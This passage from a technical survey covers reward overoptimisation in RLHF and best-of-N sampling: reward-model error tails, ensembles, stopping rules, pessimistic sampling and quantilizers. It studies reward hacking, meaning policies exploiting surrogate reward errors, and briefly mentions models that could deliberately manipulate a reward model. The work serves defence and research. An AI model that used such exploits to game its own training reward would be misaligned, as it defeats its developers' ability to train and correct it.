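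Whether a KL limit protects the true objective at all depends on the reward model's largest errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the protection can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*. This means that the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally that

exp(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

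Suppose the starting model has a probability of 1/x³ of writing an answer that scores above *x*, and that such scores are due to error. A tuned model writes these answers with a probability of 10/x and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least about 10 whatever *x* is, because the answers become rarer at the same rate as their scores grow. The KL divergence between the two models is 0.15 at x = 1,000 and 0.0003 at x = 1,000,000. At the larger value, the tuned model is almost identical to the starting model, so its answers are on average no better, yet its surrogate score is far higher. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above *x* is exp(−x), the same change produces a KL divergence of about 10 at both values of *x*.

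The theorem shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow during training, possibly along with the true value.

They also prove that loosening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. This can fail if the errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate misjudges only answers within one standard deviation of the average, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The average true value falls from 0.74 among answers that score above 1 to 0.57 among those above 2 and 0.32 among those above 4, because almost all of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers that the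 surrogate overrates.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so the trick above would not work with it. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, since the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and measured scores rather than errors. If the tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, and conclude that the KL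 penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Disagreement between reward models

The KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, but an ensemble of reward models might also indicate whether the reward is still right about the model's answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with open models. They used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a language model of 1.4 billion, and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed 25% of the gold model's choices, because human judges often disagree.

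Each ensemble had five reward models that learned from the same data. The models differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 sampled answers. The gold score did not decline when answers were selected by either of the two cautious scores, with or without reversed choices. It did decline when answers were selected by the ensemble mean and 25% of the choices were reversed. At the largest N, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% without reversed choices and 75% with them.

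The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious scores reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid the decline, and the final gold score was much lower. Combining cautious scores with a small penalty therefore worked better than using a large penalty alone. Four reward models did about as well as five, and the exact value of λ mattered little.

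In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) were less optimistic. They found that ensembles beat single reward models, and work better if their members also differ in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text. Members that differ only in the later stage, like those in Coste's ensembles, have more in common. But even ensembles with separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors. If five reward models all overrate long answers by 2 points, then the mean, the lowest score and the penalised score are also 2 points too high.

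The two studies' findings differ partly because they looked for different things. Coste and colleagues checked whether the average gold score fell within the range they tested, but an average can stay steady while a particular fault becomes more common. Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific faults in the answers. The gold model may be another reason for the difference. It is also a neural network, and if it and the small reward models both give higher scores to longer answers, the experiment counts length as true quality. Gao and colleagues cite this correlation between the models as a reason results with a gold model might not carry over to people.

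Running several large networks takes a lot of memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both. An ensemble can also save memory if its members share a single network and differ only in their final layers. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which such ensembles prevented less reward hacking than ones whose members also had small add-ons inside the network. This fits Eisenstein's finding, since members that share more of the network are likely to share more errors.

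### Experiments since 2025

Recent work mostly refines the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste's three scores are special cases or approximations of a single formula,

−c × log(average of exp(−r/c)),

where the average runs over the plausible scores *r* for an answer and *c* sets the degree of caution. Suppose that four reward models give an answer 2 and a fifth gives it 0. The mean is 1.6. The formula gives 1.57 for c = 10, 1.18 for c = 1 and 0.16 for c = 0.1, so it moves from the mean towards the lowest score as *c* shrinks. For large *c* it is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, which is the variance penalty.

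*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate how reliable each score is, and gives unreliable scores less influence on training. It works with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, so training favours the last answer and discourages the others. If the 5 is a mistake, the training signal is wrong for all four answers. The paper reports less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO on three public data sets. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty into training, and estimates it either from an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

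Averaging alone sometimes seems to be enough. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) uses one reward model to score each answer under six differently worded instructions, with 12 random variations of the model's final layers for each instruction, and averages the 72 scores. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score rose and then fell under an ordinary reward model, but kept rising under the averaged one. Plain averaging had not made Coste's ensembles safe when the data were noisy. Different instructions may vary the errors more than different random seeds do, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. Using six instructions also makes scoring take six times as much computation.

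Hong and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a confidence as well as a score, and claim a theoretical guarantee against "over-optimization". They use the word for a problem in ordinary reward model training, where the score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer can grow until the predicted probability of that preference is almost 1. Their method gives that probability a best value below 1, which moves closer to 1 as the reward model receives more sample comparisons. This makes the reward model less overconfident about the comparisons it has learned from, but doesn't guarantee that the gold score won't fall when a language model is trained against the reward model.

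The language models in the experiments by Gao, Coste, Aouad and Xue had between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Gao and colleagues also caution that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

### Could disagreement end the training?

The methods described here use uncertainty to change the scores or the weight of each score, not to decide when to stop training. Coste's reinforcement learning runs, for example, lasted for a planned number of steps no matter how much the reward models disagreed.

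The variance between the five reward models could serve as a stopping signal. In the same runs, when the language model optimised the mean score, this variance almost tripled with clean data and rose about 2.5 times with noisy data. Under the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20% with noisy data. A developer could stop when the variance has doubled, for example, but would first have to check that the gold score tends to peak around then. The threshold would have to be relative to the variance's starting value, which was much higher with noisy data. The reward models would also need a common zero point, because training on comparisons doesn't set one.

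Kurutach's rule for robots could also work here, with reward models in place of the learned simulators. Both rules would miss an exploit that works on all the reward models. Having people rate a few hundred answers at intervals during training would avoid this problem. A rough estimate of the turning point would be enough, because Gao's curve is fairly flat near its peak.

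## Choosing the best of many sampled answers

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. It is the simplest setting for testing whether more search does harm, because only N changes while the language model and the reward model stay the same. If the quality of the chosen answers falls as N grows, the extra search is the cause. Someone who has sampled 1,000 answers can also easily undo the extra search by choosing among only the first 40.

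Gao's curves describe the average over many prompts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies single problems whose answers are either right or wrong, such as maths questions and programming tasks. It derives a formula for the point at which wrong answers begin to beat right ones, and uses it to build a stopping rule that works without knowing which answers are right.

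### A contest between two groups of scores

Best-of-N succeeds on such a problem when the top-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one. With two sampled answers, the choice matters only if one is correct and the other is incorrect. Going from one answer to two therefore raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Tests in which a reward model picks the better of two answers measure something close to how often this happens.

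When N is very large, only the highest scores in each group matter, and the group that usually wins a pairwise comparison may not have the highest score overall. Yano and colleagues distinguish four typical patterns.

| Correct answers usually win a pair | Group with the highest scores at large N | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
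| No | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| No | Incorrect | Falls |

If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the second pattern occurs when correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation. The highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Using *c* for correct and *w* for incorrect answers, the top scores of the two groups are level when

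μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Solving for *n* gives the crossover,

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This formula gives the crossover in the two-type example from the chapter on the optimiser's curse. The table shows its value when the means differ by 1.

| Difference in standard deviation | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 268,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |

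The formula leaves out smaller terms and the share of answers that are correct, so it doesn't give the best N exactly. In an invented example, half of the answers are correct. Their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. A numerical calculation gives these accuracies:

| N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
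| 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 256 | 49% |
| 1,024 | 37% |

Accuracy is highest at about eight answers, and stopping at the crossover of 23 lowers it by less than three percentage points. By 256 answers, best-of-N is slightly worse than taking one answer at random.

### Small errors move the stopping point a long way

Suppose someone in this example estimates the standard deviation of the incorrect answers as 1.3 instead of 1.4. The formula then gives a crossover of 260, where accuracy is about 49% instead of 65%. An estimate of 1.2 gives 268,000, so in practice the search would never stop. Overestimating does little damage, because an estimate of 1.5 gives a crossover of 7, close to the best N.

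A few labelled answers are not enough to estimate the difference between the two standard deviations to within 0.1. With 16 correct and 16 incorrect answers, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.3, almost as large as the true difference of 0.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 300 labelled answers, more than ten times the number at which the search should stop. The formula therefore explains why accuracy falls better than it predicts where accuracy starts to fall.

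### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues' rule has to work without knowing which answers are correct. It runs as follows:

1. Sample answers and score each one with the reward model.
2. After at least 32 answers, fit two normal distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
4. If the lower distribution has the larger standard deviation, calculate n*.
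5. Stop if the number of answers has reached n*. Otherwise continue, up to the planned budget.
6. Return the highest-scoring answer so far.

They set the minimum at 32 because their approximation for the highest score is unreliable for fewer draws.

Yano and colleagues ran their tests on an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with several reward models and simulated best-of-N 1,000 times for each N.

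Their main result uses RAMO, a reward model for which accuracy falls particularly often. On problems where accuracy would have fallen, the rule gave higher accuracy than the full budget and used far fewer answers. It brought no gain on problems where accuracy kept rising. The table gives results for four other reward models, with the problems on which accuracy fell in brackets.

| Reward model | 32 answers | 8,192 answers | Rule, budget of 8,192 | Answers saved |
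|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% (15.8%) | 37.3% (3.7%) | 37.3% (7.9%) | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% (25.2%) | 37.5% (17.9%) | 37.6% (20.0%) | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% (15.7%) | 39.5% (4.9%) | 39.4% (8.6%) | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% (19.0%) | 34.3% (5.7%) | 35.0% (11.6%) | 32% |

Across all problems, sampling more answers raised accuracy with every one of these reward models, and accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers. On some problems, though, it reduced accuracy severely. The rule recovered only part of that loss and left accuracy well below its level at 32 answers, so it must often have stopped too late or not at all. Always stopping at 32 would have been better for these problems, but it would have lowered overall accuracy by three to six points. A user couldn't pick out these problems in advance, because Yano and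 colleagues identified them from the true results.

The rule's clearest benefit was saving between a fifth and a third of the answers with almost no change in overall accuracy. At some smaller budgets, overall accuracy was up to 0.4 points lower with the rule than without it.

### Why the rule catches only part of the decline

In 71% of cases, the correct answers had a higher mean score and the incorrect ones a larger variance, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. Yet overall accuracy kept rising. One likely reason is that the two standard deviations are often close, so accuracy would begin to fall only after far more samples than any budget allows.

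The scores are also often not normally distributed. On the school mathematics problems, all six reward models gave incorrect answers scores with a longer tail on the low side than the high side. Very low scores increase the standard deviation, but best-of-N never selects them, so the formula can overestimate how fast the top scores of incorrect answers grow. On another set of problems, the scores that four Skywork models gave to incorrect answers passed a test for a normal distribution in only 9% to 45% of cases.

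Step 3 can also go wrong when incorrect answers have the higher mean, as they did in 11% of cases. This is harmful mainly if the correct answers also have the larger spread, because accuracy then falls before it rises, and the rule may stop while accuracy is still low. Both conditions held in 1.4% of cases. If the rule stopped only when the means differed by at least 1, that figure would drop to 0.4%, and the rule could still act in 57% of cases. These percentages describe the real groups of correct and incorrect answers. The two fitted distributions may not match those groups and could instead separate long answers from short ones, for example.

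The rule uses the spread of scores across answers, not the reward model's uncertainty about any one score. Even a perfect reward model would give different scores to good and bad answers. Coste's cautious scores did use uncertainty, but best-of-N showed no decline with them, so a stopping rule would have had no decline to prevent.

Other rules stop when another answer isn't worth its cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treat each new answer as a box that costs something to open, as in the problem behind Xie's rule for Bayesian optimisation. Yano and colleagues compared five versions of this method with their own rule, using the same average number of answers for each. At 64 answers, the best version and their rule were both at about 32%. At 1,024 answers, their rule reached 33.9%, while the best cost-based version was at 32.2%, down from 32.6% at 128 answers. A cost-based rule keeps sampling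 while a higher score seems worth the cost, even if the higher-scoring answer is wrong.

### Choosing N with true scores

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, avoid guessing which answers are correct. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every answer. HedgeTune replaces each reward-model score with its percentile *u*, from 0 to 1. If answers at percentile *u* have an average true quality of q(u), the average true quality under best-of-N is

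∫ q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune looks for the N at which this average stops rising. In an invented example, true quality equals the percentile up to 0.95 and is 0 above that. The average is then N/(N + 1) × 0.95ᴺ⁺¹, which is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.62 with four answers, and falls to 0.07 with 50. With 50 answers, the one the reward model scores highest is usually in the top 5%, where true quality is 0, even though the model ranks the other 95% perfectly.

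Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that is too strong. It says that the average true quality of the chosen answer has at most one peak or trough as N grows, however true quality varies with the score, which would make the best N easy to find. Suppose answers are good only if they score between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance of choosing a good answer is 30% with one sample, 39% with the best of two, 3% with the best of 20 and 99% with the best of 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. There is at most one peak if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases, which may often be the case. With a calibration sample, a user can calculate the whole curve instead of relying on the theorem.

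HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-N*, which picks an answer at random with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and changed the reward so that higher scores meant lower quality, but only among the top 5%. From about N = 50 upwards, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gave true scores about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N.

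They also trained small reward models on the choices of a gold model, as Coste's team had done. With some of these reward models, the gold score of the best-of-N answer rose and then fell as N grew, and using the gold scores to choose N or λ avoided the decline. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

The method depends on true scores from prompts like those the user will face. It also uses one N for a whole data set, which Yano's results show can be far too large for some problems and too small for others.

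### A guarantee against unlimited decline

How bad can best-of-N get? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer with a bound that uses two quantities. The first, ε, is the root mean squared error of the reward model on answers that the language model typically gives. The second, *C*, measures how rare the desired answers are. If an ideal chooser would pick at random from the best tenth of answers, *C* is 10. With true quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall compared with the ideal chooser is at most about

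C/N + ε√N.

As the number of samples N grows, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to appear, but the second grows because the search finds more of the reward model's errors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.54 at N = 20, 0.19 at N = 160 and 1 at N = 10,000, where the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems the shortfall does grow as the second term describes, so a better proof could not remove the term. Suppose, for example, that the reward model gives a score of 1 to one worthless answer in every 1,000, and scores all other answers correctly, below 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-10 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

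Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − t)/β).

The user chooses β, and the method sets the threshold *t* so that the weights average 1. It then picks each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. For example, if five answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.47. The method never picks the two lowest answers, and it picks the other three with probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. A smaller β would favour the top answer more strongly.

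With scores between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than (1 + β)/β times as likely as it was under the language model. If β is 0.1, this limit is 11, so the worthless answers in the example above would come up at most 1.1% of the time, however many samples the user draws. Best-of-11 has the same limit, but here β sets the level of caution instead of N. More samples only bring the choice closer to the intended probabilities.

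For large enough N, the shortfall is at most about

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

again without constants. At the best β, which is ε/√C, the sum is about 0.09 in the numerical example, compared with 0.19 for best-of-N at its best N. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than the first term by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the best β depends on *C* and ε, which the user may not know, so the problem of choosing N becomes a problem of choosing β.

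Even with the guarantee, if the method starts out better than the bound, its results can get worse as N grows, though not worse than the bound. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method showed essentially no decline for a fixed β.

### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution differs between prompts, and estimate it from the scores alone. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and examine how closely the highest ones cluster near 1. They call a distribution with many scores near the maximum "heavy-tailed", a different meaning from the one in Kwa's theorem. According to their analysis, caution is better for these prompts because a bold method would put too much weight on high scores that may be wrong. When high scores are rare, caution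 reduces the chance of finding an outstanding answer.

The method sorts the scores and compares the top *K* with the next one, r₍K₊₁₎, by calculating

κ = average over the top K of log((1 − r₍K₊₁₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)).

It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where the user chooses κ₀, and gives an answer with score *r* a weight of

(1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

For example, with *K* = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1, if the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90, α is 1.93 and the choice of answer is cautious. Scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 give an α of 1.23 and a bolder choice. As α approaches 1, the method becomes soft best-of-N. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is then 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5, compared with only 1.8 times at α = 2.

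Hsu and colleagues tested N up to 1,024 on mathematics and chemistry questions, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. Ordinary and soft best-of-N typically improved at first and then declined. The pessimistic method avoided the decline but soon stopped improving. The adaptive method also avoided it and reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic one. The pattern was similar in a further test on general instructions, where another reward model supplied the true scores.

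The method needs no labels for a new prompt, but λ, κ₀ and *K* require validation, and the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers. The theory compares upper bounds on the shortfall, so it doesn't guarantee that the adaptive choice is better on a given prompt. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the tail estimate could also be used to decide when to stop sampling, so that fewer answers are drawn for prompts where high scores are rare, but they did not test this.

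The scores alone also don't establish whether the high-scoring answers are correct. If a fifth of the answers to a problem score close to 1, the method is equally conservative whether those answers are all correct or all wrong. Yano and colleagues show that best-of-N can keep improving in the first case, because the correct answers have the highest scores. Their own rule distinguishes the two cases only under the assumption that the higher-scoring group is correct. Checking a few of the top-scoring answers against the true results would test that assumption directly.

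## Limits on search that come with guarantees

Sometimes nobody can check the top-scoring candidates, and the user doesn't know where the surrogate is wrong. Two proposals from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, limit the search in ways that work wherever the errors are. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* requires a trusted method of choosing candidates as its starting point, while a stopping rule for reinforcement learning requires a bound on the surrogate's overall error.

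### Choosing at random from the top

A quantilizer picks a random action from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, ranked by estimated value (Taylor's work, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might be the actions people would probably take. With q = 0.01, a program could draw 1,000 actions from it, score them with the surrogate and pick one of the top ten at random.

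Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer never picks an action outside the top fraction. Actions inside it have a total probability of *q* under the base distribution, and scaling this up to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

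Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. Taylor's paper gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. If one in a million human trades would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses those trades as its base distribution would cause one with at most one trade in ten thousand. The surrogate determines which trades are in the top 1%, but the bound holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate.

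Exact search has no such limit, because it always returns the same action, which the base distribution might produce once in a billion draws. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then taking the highest score has the same weakness. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a limit either. In Kwa and colleagues' example, the tuned model wrote extreme answers ten million times as often as the starting model, although the KL divergence was only 0.15.

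A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible with this guarantee. The guarantee must hold even if a single action causes all the harm, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A quantilizer maximises the average score by raising the highest-scoring actions to this limit until their probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-N obeys a similar limit, with N in place of 1/q.

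*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to an agent whose reward signal may be faulty. The agent visits every state, then settles in one picked at random from those with a high observed reward. If 100 states qualify and one of them has a high observed reward only because of a faulty sensor, the agent has a 1% chance of settling there. According to the paper, a softmax choice, as used in soft best-of-N, has no comparable guarantee.

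### How small should q be?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the surrogate's score and a part that the score leaves out. Suppose this second part is never positive and lowers true performance by at most *k* on average under the base distribution. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of that distribution, ranked by score, then has an average true value of at least its average score minus *k*/*q*.

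If scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction *q* has an average score of 1 − q/2. The guaranteed value is therefore 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k).

| Hidden cost *k* | Best *q* | Guaranteed value | Guarantee from copying the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.125 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
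| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The right amount of search depends on how much harm the base distribution already does. A user can estimate that harm without knowing the surrogate's errors. If *n* past decisions caused no disaster, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3/*n*. After 30,000 such decisions, the limit is one in 10,000, and *q* = 0.01 keeps the risk below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million decisions without a disaster, and the records would have to include harms that appear late.

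Carey also proves that the quantilizer loses its advantage if the hidden part can be positive without limit. If the hidden losses are limited, either exact search or copying the base distribution has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If the losses are unlimited too, only copying has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop a rare, extremely valuable action that offset the harm from other actions.

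### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a misleading surrogate. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the surrogate rewarded leaning forward. A car had to reach the finish line, but the surrogate rewarded being far to the right. In a pinball game, players could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers imitated the human runs that scored highest on the surrogate.

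Ordinary reinforcement learning reached high surrogate scores but low true scores in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. In the hopping robot game, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the human runs, but larger values of *q* hardly helped. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. This may be partly because a quantilizer has fewer examples to learn from. The pinball data had only 380 runs, so a quantilizer that learns from the top 10% has 38.

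### Objections to quantilizers

*Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious source is records of human decisions, but a quantilizer based on them never takes an action that people would never take, even if it is the best one available.

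MIRI also lists a more technical problem with using a quantilizer repeatedly. Suppose a trading program decides 20 times whether to buy or sell, and the base distribution chooses each with a probability of one half. With q = 0.5, a quantilizer takes the higher-scoring option every time. This only doubles the probability of each decision, but it raises the probability of the whole sequence from about one in a million to one. If that sequence causes a crash, the crash becomes certain.

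The remedy is to rank whole sequences instead of single decisions, though this lowers performance somewhat. With two decisions, each with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, taking the top 12.5% of each gives an average total score of 1.88, but the risk can reach 64 times its base level. Taking the top 12.5% of pairs gives an average of 1.67, and the risk is at most 8 times its base level. If harms add up across decisions, ranking single decisions is safe, because total harm still rises by at most a factor of 1/q.

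The guarantee is also useless when harm is common under the base distribution. If one action in 100 causes a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause a disaster every time without violating the guarantee. A quantilizer may still help in such a case. In the two-type example from the chapter on the optimiser's curse, half of all candidates belong to the bad type B, so there is no useful guarantee, but sampling from the top 5% by score gives an average true value of 1.0, compared with −2.4 for taking the top-scoring candidate among 1,000 of each type. Sampling from the top 1% gives 0.8, but the top 0.1% gives −2.0, so a badly chosen *q* can lose almost all of the benefit.

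Later writers call the wider family of such methods *soft optimisation*. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a forum page that collects posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A 2023 post listed there asks why quantilizers do not also cut off the highest scores. Taylor's guarantee assumes nothing about where the harm lies, so it gives no reason to exclude the highest scores. If the user knows that errors get worse as scores rise, cutting them off can help, as it would in the two-type example.

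### How constraints turn a search away from the true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from a bound on the surrogate's error. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If we treat the frequencies as coordinates, every policy is a point, and every reward function defines a direction in which the return rises fastest.

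The error of a surrogate reward is the angle between it and the true reward, after removing from each any part that adds the same amount to every policy's return. At an angle of 0, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving straight in the surrogate's direction also raises the true return.

But a search cannot keep moving in a straight line. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, partly because no frequency can be negative. When the search reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side in whichever direction still raises the surrogate return, which can take it away from the true reward.

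For example, suppose the surrogate and true rewards differ by 30 degrees and a side turns the search 70 degrees from the surrogate's direction. If the search turns directly away from the true reward, it moves at 100 degrees to that reward, and each unit of movement adds 0.34 to the surrogate return and takes 0.17 from the true return. If it turns directly towards the true reward, the angle is only 40 degrees and each unit adds 0.77 to the true return. The surrogate return rises by 0.34 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

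### Stopping when the angle gets too wide

Let *t* be the largest possible angle between the two rewards, and *p* the angle between the next step and the surrogate's direction. The step is at most t + p from the true direction, so it cannot reduce the true return if

t + p ≤ 90 degrees.

If *t* is 30 degrees, the search may continue while *p* is at most 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if *p* were any larger, some true reward within 30 degrees of the surrogate would fall.

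The user can check this condition without seeing the true reward. The surrogate return rises fastest when *p* is 0, and the condition holds as long as the rise per unit of movement is at least sin(t) times that maximum. The search therefore stops when the rate drops below 17% of the maximum for a *t* of 10 degrees, 50% for 30 degrees, and 87% for 60 degrees. In Gao's experiments on language models, the surrogate score gave no sign of the peak, but here a user who has a bound on the error can tell when to stop from how much the surrogate's rise has slowed.

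The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that picks actions at random.
2. Find the possible direction in which the surrogate return rises fastest.
3. Stop if the rise per unit of movement is below sin(t) times the maximum.
4. Otherwise move in that direction until the search reaches a side of the region, then return to step 2.

(The inequality in step 3 of the paper's pseudocode is reversed, but it is correct in the proof.) The rate of improvement never increases along this path, so once a step fails the test, all later steps fail too. The rule therefore stops at whichever policy on the path has the best worst-case true return.

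### How much early stopping gave up

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew true rewards at random and mixed each with a second random reward to make surrogates at different angles to the true one. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the surrogate harder. Larger angles tended to produce larger falls. The surrogates were random mixtures, not models learned from data, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often learned rewards fail.

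Following the exact path would have taken too much computation, so they approximated it with two standard training methods and gave the rule the correct angle. The rule prevented every fall, although numerical problems left 320 runs without a result. The table shows how much true reward early stopping lost compared with optimising the surrogate fully, for one of the training methods. The other method gave similar results.

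| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |

The average loss over all runs was about 26%, although four runs in five had no fall to prevent. Even in the runs with a fall, stopping often lost more reward than it saved. On a line fitted to those runs, the average loss is 39% when the fall is tiny and zero when the fall is about 21%, though individual runs varied widely. The rule loses so much reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

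They also derive a penalty that can replace stopping. The optimiser searches all policies, not just those on one path, and the penalty lowers a policy's score for movement at right angles to the surrogate's direction. If *t* is 30 degrees, each unit of sideways movement cancels 0.58 units of progress. The policy with the best penalised score has the best worst-case return of any policy. They did not test this version.

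### Where a bound on the error could come from

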